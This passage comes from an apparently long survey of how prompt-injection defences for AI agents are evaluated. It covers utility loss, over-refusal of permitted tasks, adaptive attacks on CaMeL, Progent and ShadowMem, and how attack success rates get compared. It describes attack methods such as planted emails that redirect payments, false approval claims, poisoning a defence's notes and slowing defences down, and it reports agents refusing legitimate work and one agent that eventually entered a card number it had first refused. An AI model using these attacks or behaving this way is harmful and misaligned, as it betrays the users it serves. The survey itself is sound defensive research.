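Some of this loss is avoidable. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model further, rewarding it for keeping the planted text as data. On editing tasks, which the extra training did not include, the share of planted texts the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still obeyed them in less than 1% of cases. The planted texts were fixed, so the result may not hold against an adaptive attacker.

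### Absolute and relative loss

Let U₀ be the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completes without the defence, and U₁ the share it completes with it. Then

absolute loss = U₀ − U₁

relative loss = (U₀ − U₁) ÷ U₀

In AgentDyn, an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B completed 10% of the tasks without a defence. With Tool Filter, which limits the agent to the tools that seem relevant at the start, it completed 5%. The absolute loss is only 5 percentage points, but the relative loss is 50%, because the agent completed half as many tasks. An agent that dropped from 90% to 85% would have the same absolute loss but a relative loss of under 6%.

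A weak agent or a hard benchmark keeps the absolute loss small, because the agent completes few tasks even without the defence. Having so few completed tasks can also make the relative loss unreliable. AgentDyn has 60 user tasks, so the 50% relative loss is a drop from six completed tasks to three. A paper should therefore report U₀, U₁ and the number of tasks, to let readers calculate both losses and judge how far to trust them.

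Some losses are large in both absolute and relative terms. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a detector whose false alarms cut GPT-4o's benign utility in AgentDojo from 69.0% to 41.5%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or 40% of the original utility. By contrast, *SecPO* (2026) reports that its training defence kept utility close to the undefended model's on nine benchmarks.

### Permitted requests that look risky

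Most ordinary tasks look nothing like an attack, so an agent can do well on them and still refuse many legitimate requests that involve money, passwords or private files. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 sets of matched tasks. The tasks in each set share tools and a workflow, and they include one that looks risky but is permitted and one that looks routine but is forbidden.

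GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the permitted ones. Kimi K3 was equally safe and completed 58.7%, so GPT-5.5's extra failures didn't make it safer on this test. Lack of skill probably explains few of the failures on permitted tasks, because an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of those tasks, while the original completed 37.1%. However, the uncensored version acted safely on only 66.4% of the forbidden tasks, compared with 97.4% for the original.

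Defences that train the model can also make it react to superficial features of a request. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), moving a harmless task to the end of the prompt raised the rejection rate from below 10% to as much as 90%. A test of permitted requests should therefore vary their position in the prompt and include some words that attackers often use.

### BLINDSPOT and its safe twins

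BLINDSPOT, which Asif and colleagues published in September 2026, measures unsafe actions and unnecessary refusals in long conversations. It has 35 scenarios in seven settings, including finance, software operations and customer service. Ten of the scenarios involve more than one setting.

A language model plays the user. In a typical attack, it starts with legitimate requests, adds pressure such as a false claim of approval, and then asks for something forbidden. If the agent refuses, the model tries a different justification. Other attacks enter through documents, tool results or memory. The agent's tools change a simulated environment, so an approval that was valid early in the conversation may have expired by the time the agent acts. Episodes average 14.7 turns.

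For selected attacks, Asif and colleagues also wrote a "safe twin", a closely matched request that the rules permit. In one scenario, a finance analyst asks for a summary of a confidential report, then asks for it to be sent outside the company without the required approval. In the safe twin, the analyst asks for the same report to be sent to an authorised colleague. A good agent refuses the attack and carries out the safe twin.

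Programs check what the agent's tools did, judge models assess, for example, whether a refusal was justified, and people review unclear cases. Judging only the agent's final reply would have missed 22% of the unsafe outcomes and 18% of the unnecessary refusals that the full process found.

The table shows five of the 13 models. The first four columns of figures give the share of attacks that led to an unsafe action within each turn limit. The fifth comes from a control in which the attacker could not see the agent's replies.

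| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length | Full length, replies hidden | Safe twins completed | Safe twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 95% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 1% | 74% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 3% | 98% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 11% | 85% | 15% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 37% | 62% | 32% |

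A four-turn test would have found about 60% of Mistral Large 3's failures but only about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's. Letting the attacker see the replies multiplied the unsafe rate by 1.6 for Mistral and by 4 for Claude, though Claude's ratio is rough because it comes from rates rounded to 1% and 4%. Frequent refusals do not make an agent safe, since Mistral refused the most safe twins of all 13 models and also had the highest unsafe rate.

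Some of the published figures conflict. By the paper's definitions, an agent cannot both complete a safe twin and refuse it, yet Llama's completion and refusal rates add up to 107%, which is too high to be a rounding error. If the 9% refusal rate is correct, Llama completed at most 91%. A separate chart shows no failures in the first four turns, although 11 of the 13 models had some failures within a single turn. The chart covers only 16 failures.

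### Llama-3.3-70B or Claude Opus 4.6?

Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 4% of attacks and left 26% of safe twins unfinished. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 7% and 2%. Which is better depends on how often attacks occur and what each kind of error costs. If a is the share of requests that are attacks, H the cost of an unsafe action and L the cost of leaving a permitted task undone, then

expected cost per request = a × unsafe rate × H + (1 − a) × unfinished rate × L

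Claude has the lower expected cost when 0.03 × a × H is greater than 0.24 × (1 − a) × L, or

H ÷ L > 8 × (1 − a) ÷ a

| Share of requests that are attacks | Claude is better if one unsafe action costs more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 unfinished tasks |
| 1% | 792 unfinished tasks |
| 0.1% | 7,992 unfinished tasks |

If one request in a thousand is an attack, Llama is the better choice for an assistant that only fills in calendars, because no wrong entry is as bad as 8,000 unfinished tasks. Claude could be better for an agent that can empty a company's bank account. If Llama really completed only 91% of the safe twins, the 8 in the formula falls to 5.7, which changes the thresholds but not the overall conclusion.

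The difference in safety is also less certain than the difference in usefulness. BLINDSPOT has just over 2,500 episodes. If Asif and colleagues divided them evenly among the models, each model had about 190, and 4% and 7% would be at most about 8 and 13 unsafe outcomes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The same reasoning applies to a single suspicious passage. Hermon and colleagues show that a filter should remove a passage if the probability that it is an attack exceeds

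cost of losing a harmless passage ÷ (cost of losing a harmless passage + cost of obeying an attack)

The best threshold for a filter depends on the product. If obeying an attack is 99 times as bad as losing a harmless passage, the filter should remove any passage with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translation tool that cannot take actions, losing text may be the worse error, so the threshold should be much higher.

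### How false alarms build up

The baseline formula for repeated attacks also applies to false alarms. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it interrupts 63% of tasks that take 100 actions. The figure is only 3.4% at AgentDojo's average task length and 6.9% at AgentDyn's. Evaluations therefore need to measure utility over the same number of actions as security. A developer who tests security over 100 actions but utility on AgentDojo's tasks would see almost none of the interruptions that users will experience. BLINDSPOT has a similar gap, because it reports unsafe rates at four lengths but completion rates only for full episodes.

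The errors may not be independent. A filter that flags a harmless command will probably flag it again when the agent repeats it. A false-alarm rate of 1% could make as few as 1% of tasks impossible if the alarms all fell in the same tasks, or affect every task if each had exactly one. Li and colleagues found that errors accumulated in Progent, a defence that updates the agent's access to tools while the agent works. Over long tasks, Progent ended up blocking almost every useful tool, and GPT-4o's utility without attacks fell from 53.3% to 6.7%. Defences need to be tested directly on long tasks, because the formula cannot predict such a collapse from the error rate on short ones.

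The damage also depends on what happens after a false alarm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions in two stages. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls. A slower second stage reviews the flagged actions, which cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Both miss rates are based on only 52 real dangerous actions.

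At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about a third of 100-action tasks would still have at least one false alarm. But the agent can continue after a block, because the classifier gives it a reason and the agent usually finds another way. The system stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An evaluation should therefore count false alarms, retries and failed tasks separately.

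### PromptArmor

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than most defence papers. The defence uses a separate language model to check whether a tool result contains planted instructions. If it does, the model quotes them, and a program deletes the matching text before the agent reads the rest. Shi and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo's 629 cases with an agent based on GPT-4.1. A false positive is a clean tool result that the filter flags, and a false negative is a contaminated one that it misses.

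| Defence | False positives | False negatives | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.27% | 54.53% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.35% | 6.84% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.68% | 0.47% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.02% | 0.00% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.35% | 0.08% |
| DataSentinel | 0.10% | 48.78% | 46.38% | 38.63% |

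The error rates help explain the figures in the last two columns. DataSentinel almost never flagged a clean tool result, yet the agent using it had much lower utility under attack than the undefended agent. The loss must therefore arise mainly when DataSentinel detects an attack, perhaps because it blocks the whole result. PromptArmor removes only the planted text, so the agent can finish the task.

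The GPT-3.5 version shows that reducing one kind of error in a filter can increase another. Before Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions, the filter had a false positive rate of 0.06% and a false negative rate of 60.24%. Adding the definition cut the attack success rate from 34.50% to 6.84%, but it also reduced utility under attack from 70.07% to 51.35%.

The paper does not report utility without an attack, and the rise in utility under attack from 64.27% to 72.02% with GPT-4.1 does not show whether the filter harms ordinary work. AgentDojo counts a task as completed under attack only if the attack fails, so stopping attacks raises the figure even if the filter does some harm. The paper also reports false positives per tool result, so a difference that looks negligible in the table could matter a great deal to someone who uses the agent all day. If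 errors were independent, a rate of 0.56% would affect 43% of tasks that read 100 results, compared with 7% at GPT-4o's rate of 0.07%.

### Interruptions, time and money

A defence can avoid both refusals and unsafe actions by asking the user what to do, but benchmarks often leave out the burden of these interruptions. The agents in AgentDyn kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without it. This made the tasks testable, but the results cannot show how often a defence would interrupt a real user.

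Frequent permission requests also weaken security. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. In a study it describes, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was making the case for its own alternative. But a test that assumes Maria will catch every dangerous request still overstates the protection she gets. Evaluators should report the number of permission requests per task and use a realistic rate of wrong approvals.

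Total time and money can be misleading measures when a defence blocks a lot of work. Wang and colleagues measured running time and the amount of text processed alongside security and utility, and found that a fast defence is sometimes fast only because it stops tasks early. Dividing the total time by the number of completed tasks corrects for this. In an invented example, an undefended agent spends 100 minutes on 100 tasks and completes 80, which is 1.25 minutes per completed task. With a defence, it spends 60 minutes and completes 30, which is 2 minutes per completed task. The time per completed task rises by 60%, even though the total time falls by 40%.

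### When disruption is the attacker's goal

The stranger might be a business rival who would be satisfied if Maria's assistant failed to enter a client meeting in her calendar, even if it never sent out her bank statement. If her filter stops the whole run whenever it detects an attack, the rival can cause this failure with an email that the filter catches easily. The standard ASR would record a successful defence because no statement went out.

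An attacker can also slow down defences that reason at length before each action. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that planted text can make such a defence run up to 148 times slower, and that one poisoned document can delay other agents that share it. A time limit does not solve the problem, because an agent whose check times out must either act unchecked or stop working.

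Testers should include disruption among the attacker's goals and count an attack as successful if the agent does not finish the user's task in a reasonable time. Security against disruption attacks is measured by how much utility is lost.

### A plot instead of a single score

Some papers combine security and utility in one number. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds utility under attack to 100 minus the ASR. In its banking tests, an undefended agent based on Llama-3.1-8B scores 102.09, while an agent that refused everything would score 100. Asif and colleagues use a better formula:

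score = √(benign completion rate × (1 − unsafe rate))

An agent that refuses everything now scores zero, but the formula still sets a fixed trade-off between safety and usefulness. It ranks GPT-4.5 (85.5) above Claude Opus 4.6 (83.1), though a bank might reasonably prefer Claude because it acted unsafely in 4% of attacks, compared with 15% for GPT-4.5.

A plot leaves that decision to the reader. This one uses BLINDSPOT's figures for five models, and each name begins at the model's position.

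```
Safe twins completed
100% |
     |      Llama-3.3-70B
 95% | GPT-5.6 Sol
     |
 90% |           Gemini 2.5 Pro
     |              GPT-4.5
 85% |
     |
 80% |
     |
 75% |   Claude Opus 4.6
     +----+----+----+----+
     0%   5%   10%  15%  20%
     Attacks that led to an unsafe action
```

Better models are higher up and further to the left. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Opus 4.6 on both measures, so on these figures Sol is the better choice for anyone who can use it, however they weigh safety against completing safe twins. The choice between Sol and Llama depends on that weighting, because Llama completed slightly more safe twins but Sol was safer.

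A plot of a defence's task completion against its attack success rate should include the same agent without the defence. A filter with an adjustable threshold needs several points, one for each setting. The vertical axis should show completed tasks, not a score calculated by the defence's own controller, like the one in GT-MCP. The attack success rate should come from tests with an adaptive attacker. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) plotted utility against resistance to an adaptive attacker for several defences, including PromptArmor, and none did well on both.

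## Do defences outside the model need a different test?

Filters and training methods are meant to keep an attacker from persuading the model. An out-of-band defence checks the model's tool calls against a set of rules, in case an attacker has persuaded it. More persuasive text doesn't help the attacker get past this check unless it also changes what the rules allow, so an attack program that searches only for such text can miss the defence's weakest points.

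### One email task, step by step

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to email her latest bank statement to her accountant and answer any questions in the accountant's recent mail. The assistant has a good reason to open the statement and send mail, so the defence can't simply forbid either action.

1. Before the assistant reads any mail, the defence works out what the request needs: the contacts, the inbox, one file and one outgoing message.
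2. The assistant looks up the accountant in Maria's contacts, and the defence restricts outgoing mail to that address.
3. The assistant reads the inbox, where a stranger's email claims that the accountant has a new address.
4. The model believes the email and produces a call that would send the statement to the stranger.
5. Ordinary program code intercepts the call. A policy-based defence compares the recipient with the permitted address. A label-based one checks where the recipient's address came from, and finds an untrusted email. Both block the call.
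6. The assistant receives an error message, tries the address from the contacts and succeeds.

Even if the stranger's messages still mislead the model, the statement goes to the accountant. But this protection depends on step 2. If the stranger could edit Maria's contacts, or if she had told the assistant to use whatever address the latest email gives, the same code would allow the theft.

### CaMeL, FIDES and Progent

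CaMeL separates planning from reading. One language model receives only Maria's request and writes a program for the whole task. A second model reads the mail and extracts the accountant's questions, but it cannot call tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classes this design as a version of the "Dual LLM" pattern. The stranger's email can change a value in the program but can't add a step. CaMeL also records the origin of every value and checks it against a policy before each tool call.

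*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, which enforces rules about where data may go. Each piece of data has one label for whether the agent can trust it and another for who may see it. Anything the agent derives from the data inherits these labels, a technique called taint tracking. A rule can then block a payment that depends on an untrusted email, or a message that would reveal a bank statement to an outsider.

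*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits the agent to the tool calls its task needs. Its policy is a list of rules, each naming a tool and setting conditions on the values passed to it. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, Progent does not track where a value came from.

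### What the guarantee covers

Progent's guarantee concerns changes to the policy. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one did not. A program called an SMT solver checks this for all possible values, so no wording can get a new permission past it unnoticed. Any expansion needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink.

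The guarantee does not make the agent safe, because the solver does not check that every call in A(P) is harmless. The guarantee would hold even if the first policy let the agent send bank statements to anyone.

The guarantee also doesn't explain Progent's best-known result, a fall in attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The result therefore reflects how rarely the attacks led to a harmful permission, not the effect of the solver's warnings.

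Four parts of such a defence still need testing.

| What to test | How it can fail | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| The policy or labels | A rule is too broad, or untrusted data has a trusted label | Send harmful and harmless tool calls straight to the checking program |
| The component that writes the policy | Planted text persuades it to add a permission | Compare the policies it writes with and without an attack |
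| Harmful actions that the policy allows | The attacker changes a detail of a permitted call | Use attack goals that need only permitted calls |
| User approval | The user accepts a harmful request | Measure real users' decisions |

The test in the first row needs no language model. The defence should work whatever tool calls the model makes, so testers can let the attacker choose the calls directly. The result then doesn't depend on whether the attack text was persuasive enough.

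*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded with automatically written policies, mostly because the attacker's tools closely resembled the ones the task needed. No attacks succeeded with policies written by people.

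Attackers can target the policy-writing model because it reads tool results. Progent reduces this exposure by first asking the model whether a policy update could be necessary, without showing it the tool result. Shi and colleagues attacked the update step with two handwritten texts and an automated attack program, and the attack success rate rose only slightly.

The ASR fell to zero when a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. But the reviewer in this test would never grant unrestricted access to payments. Real users may be far less careful, since Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests.

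### Harm within the rules

Suppose a supplier sends Maria an invoice for more than they agreed, and she asks her assistant to pay what she owes. The assistant needs the payment tool and the supplier is a legitimate recipient, but the amount is wrong.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 cases of this kind. In one, a buyer complains about a damaged item and claims a refund of $1,074.99, although the platform's order record authorises $899.99. The user has told the agent to rely on the order record, so the correct answer is $899.99. The buyer may demand the higher sum, invent a refund rule or claim that the system can't process less.

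Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with a defence that restricts tool calls. The restriction barely helped because the attacks used the tools the task required and changed only values that the agent looked up along the way.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They also removed two of AgentDojo's travel attacks, which steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because they argue that even a person could not detect them. They state both exclusions clearly, but a reader who sees only the 1.0% could easily assume it covers such cases.

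### AutoDojo: one attacker, ten defences

AutoDojo compares defences inside and outside the model against the same adaptive attacker, which is rare. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences in three classes: prompt-level, filter-based and system-level.

The attack program starts from existing attack texts. In each iteration, a language model studies the most successful texts so far, guesses what kind of defence is present and writes a new text. The program tries this text on every user request that would lead the agent to read it, and the attacker sees only the number of successes. The attacker gets six iterations for each combination of goal and location, which is few compared with the hundreds of queries in other tests.

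The table shows the results for a GPT-4o-mini agent on 389 AgentDojo cases. "Fixed attack" is AgentDojo's standard template.

| Defence | Class | Tasks completed without attack | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
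| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | System | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | System | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | System | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | System | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard deletes sentences that look like instructions. In one case, AutoDojo got past it with an ordinary-looking bill that named the attacker's account as the payee. The user had already asked the agent to pay the bill, so the bill didn't need to contain any instructions.

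The four system-level defences did much better. DRIFT checks tool calls against a plan and uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions, which may explain why rewriting the text helped attackers against it. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value comes from untrusted content. Ma and several co-authors also developed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful.

For some defences, AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues required it to produce a new text. A real attacker could use whichever attack works better, so fairer figures are at least 8.2% for Progent and 6.4% for ROPE.

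CaMeL's ASR was at most 1.8% on all five models tested. All the successful attacks were in the travel setting, possibly because some travel attacks only need the agent to recommend a hotel, which CaMeL's checks on tool calls would not stop. However, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks with CaMeL as without it.

Progent did less well on the longer, more open-ended tasks of AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent reduced the fixed attack's success rate in the everyday-assistant setting from 80.0% to 31.0%. Across all three AgentDyn settings, the agent completed only 6.7% of ordinary tasks with Progent. An agent that fails most ordinary tasks can therefore still carry out a substantial share of attacks.

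The low rates for system-level defences are also lower bounds. The attacker knew the general types of defence but not which one it faced. To save money, Ma and colleagues optimised the attacks on Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper model writing the policies and plans, then measured the results with GPT-4o writing them. An attacker who practised on the real configuration or ran more iterations might do better. Against PIGuard, the ASR rose from 26.0% with two iterations to 30.8% with twelve.

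### Reproducing Progent's result

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, repeated part of Progent's evaluation with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as both agent and policy writer. They used eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the test three times. Their adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that presented the harmful action as an authorised part of the task, so that the policy writer would permit it.

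| Setting | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the average ASR to about a sixth, which supports the original finding on a different model. The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% is much weaker evidence, because it reflects only 17 successes over the three runs with the fixed attack and 13 with the adaptive one. Successes rose from 4 to 8 in banking and fell from 13 to 5 in Slack. The workspace cases don't test Progent, because the agent ignored the attacks there even without it.

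The adaptive attack may have failed for a reason that has nothing to do with Progent's strength. A harmful call goes through only if the agent attempts it and the defence allows it:

P(success) = P(agent attempts the call) × P(defence allows it, given the attempt)

Suppose a fixed attack makes the agent attempt the call 60% of the time, and the defence allows 10% of those attempts. The ASR is 6%. A subtler attack might make the agent attempt the call only 20% of the time but get 20% of those attempts past the defence, for an ASR of 4%. Judged by ASR, the defence did better against the second attack, even though it allowed twice the share of attempts.

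Narisetty and colleagues suspect something similar happened here, because their template used softer language than the fixed attack. They did not run the template against the undefended agent, so we can't tell how persuasive it was. Logging attempted and blocked calls separately would also have helped to show this.

A weak model adds to the problem, because when it fails to carry out an attack, the defence appears to have stopped it. The result was stable across the three runs, but they all used the same tasks and the same template. They are little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who tries hundreds of texts, or one who needs only permitted tools.

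Using Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### When the defence keeps its own record

A check on a single tool call can miss a theft that takes several innocent-looking steps. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ShadowMem, which keeps security notes separate from the agent's own memory. A small language model updates the notes on every turn. The same model, with different instructions, then reads them and approves or rejects the agent's next action. ShadowMem works outside the agent's model, but its decisions come from another trained model rather than fixed rules, so it offers no guarantee like Progent's.

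ShadowMem cut the success rate of tool-chaining attacks by a malicious user from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. A trained judge that read the full history without notes let 16.7% of attacks through. The published percentages fit a test set of only 24 attacks, which would mean two attacks succeeded against ShadowMem and four against the judge.

The notes give the attacker something new to corrupt. Wang and colleagues tested this with attackers who knew progressively more. The last two rows also used a stronger attacker, a coding agent based on GPT-5.5.

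| What the attacker knew | ASR, malicious user | ASR, third party |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| How the defence works | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| The reasons for each rejection as well | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| The contents of the notes as well | 25.0% | 0.0% |

In the published example of a successful attack, the user gave an innocent explanation in advance for each suspicious fact the notes would record. Nothing the agent saw could disprove these explanations, so the facts appeared harmless in the notes. A third party could not do this, because the user's genuine request stayed in the notes for comparison.

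A test of such a defence has to examine the agent's actions and also check whether false claims enter the notes and whether early warning signs are still there when they matter. ShadowMem's training penalises long notes, and doubling the penalty raised the attack success rate from 8.3% to 20.8%, apparently because the shorter notes left out important information. Over hundreds of turns, the notes would have to leave out much more. The longest attack in the tests lasted 24 turns and the average was 3.4, so the results don't show how ShadowMem would perform in a conversation lasting weeks.

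Progent also has state that can become unsafe. A permission that Maria approves for one step stays in force until a later update removes it, and an attacker may be able to use it before then. A long test should therefore check which permissions remain after the agent no longer needs them.

### Harder to beat, or just less tested?

Out-of-band defences should be harder to defeat. Narisetty and colleagues point out that programmers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of database queries, not by recognising malicious ones. Similarly, a program that compares two addresses gives the same result however persuasive an email is, even if the email changes what the model tries to do.

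Some long tests support this. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an adaptive attacker for hundreds of rounds against nine defence configurations meant to protect secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check written in ordinary code inspected each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But a program can search for a known secret much more easily than it can decide whether an invoice is correct.

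The opposing view is that these defences look strong because few people have seriously tried to break them. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked was of this kind. AutoDojo used a small budget, and the reproduction of Progent used one template. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent and a "CaMeL-style" policy check on 200 cases per model, but not the full CaMeL system, and warns that its conclusions may not apply to other versions. CaMeL's developers found that private data can leak indirectly, for example through errors an attacker deliberately causes.

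Both views are partly right, because they apply to different attacks. AutoDojo provides evidence that structure helps when the attacker needs a forbidden action, since the same attacker did far better against most filters. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that restricting tools offers almost no protection when permitted actions are enough. An attacker who knows the policy would naturally choose a goal that permitted actions can achieve.

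Narisetty and colleagues say the next experiment should be an adaptive attack that uses only permitted actions. The 90 cases from Zhang and colleagues provide suitable goals, but their attackers plant text beforehand and cannot adapt to the policy. Giving those goals to an attacker like AutoDojo's would test these defences where they are most likely to fail.

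## When can two defences' results be compared?

A developer who is choosing a defence for Maria's assistant finds two papers. Attackers got past defence A in 10% of cases and past defence B in 30%, so A looks three times as good. But A's testers allowed one attempt per case, while B's testers allowed 15. If all attempts on B are independent and have the same chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 30%, which gives p ≈ 2.4%

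By this calculation, a single attempt beats A about four times as often as it beats B, and an attacker with 15 attempts would beat A in 79% of cases. A is therefore the weaker defence, although its published figure is better.

### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) have flaws of this kind. A developer wants to know how well a defence will cope with future attacks, and the ASR from a test only estimates this. Statisticians call the real-world quantity they want to estimate the "estimand".

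Two defences' ASRs can be compared only if they estimate the same thing. Similarly, doctors would not compare a new treatment's two-year survival rate with an old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part. Four choices determine what an ASR estimates.

| Choice | What it settles | How two tests of Maria's assistant could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Which outcomes count as a successful attack | One counts any attempt to send the bank statement, the other only a statement that arrives |
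| Goals | Which attacker goals the test cases represent | One covers theft, the other also covers biased purchases |
| Conditions | What the attacker knows, can reach and can spend | One attacker reads the assistant's replies, the other doesn't |
| Aggregation | How the results of single attempts become one result per goal | One counts successful attempts, the other counts goals reached at least once in 15 attempts |

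Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each test accurately measures its estimand. A larger sample helps with neither, because it reduces only the error due to chance.

Two defences' results can be compared only if the test measures the same quantity for both, and an identical procedure does not guarantee this. If developers train a new system on a benchmark's questions, its score no longer measures the same thing as the scores of earlier systems. A defence trained on AgentDojo's attack templates would have a similar advantage. A valid comparison may even require different procedures. A test of offensive language in Canada needs different material in English and in French, and two defences may likewise need different attack texts.

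### 392 replies against one

The clearest mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues describe is in a 2023 paper on chatbot jailbreaks. The paper reported that its method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for GCG, an optimiser that searches for effective wording. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. It collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. GCG got a single reply per request. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent replies would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time.

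Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests and 49 replies to each at every setting, to find out how much the settings themselves contributed. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the chance that a single reply was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 49 rose steadily with randomness.

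The two measures diverged because extra randomness spread the risk differently across requests. It lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and a small chance on each try becomes a large one over 49 tries. These changes offset each other in the average. The settings did sometimes affect the single-reply rate, which rose somewhat on the smaller 7-billion-parameter version.

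Chouldechova and colleagues then checked the baseline of another study, which had tried 17 jailbreak methods about 50 times each but a plain request only once. When they sent the plain requests 50 times, with the model set to give very random outputs, 83% succeeded on Llama 2 7B. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%. Different judges produced the two figures, so they do not prove that the methods are equally good, but repetition could account for most of the apparent benefit of a sophisticated attack. The same mistake can make a defence look better or worse than it is. If testers attack the defended agent 50 times per case, they need to attack the undefended agent 50 times as well.

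### When attempts are not independent

The 2.4% figure for defence B relies on the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the first attempt always succeeds in 30% of cases and no attempt succeeds in the rest, B's single-attempt rate is 30%, and A is the better defence against a single attempt. An attacker who learns might instead never succeed at the first attempt, as happened with two of the three models in Security Arena, and B's single-attempt rate would then be close to zero. A's result is just as hard to extend, since its ASR after 15 attempts could be anything from 10% to 100%.

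Repetition can also weaken an agent without any effort from the attacker. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects the security of web agents, describes an agent called Skyvern filling in a job application form that asks for a credit card number at the end. Skyvern did not detect that it had submitted the form, so it kept refilling it. It first rejected the card field as unsafe, later dismissed it as irrelevant and finally entered the number, although its safety instructions had not changed.

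The formula can therefore show that two figures may not be comparable, but it can't replace a count of the cases in which B's first attempt succeeded.

### Two meanings of success on WASP

Two papers can also use the same benchmark but report different quantities. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests web agents on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects, where an attacker can post text but does not control the sites. The benchmark has two attack success rates (ASRs). The intermediate ASR is the share of cases in which the agent starts on the attacker's task, and the end-to-end ASR is the share in which it finishes. Agents started in 16–86% of cases but finished in at most 17%.

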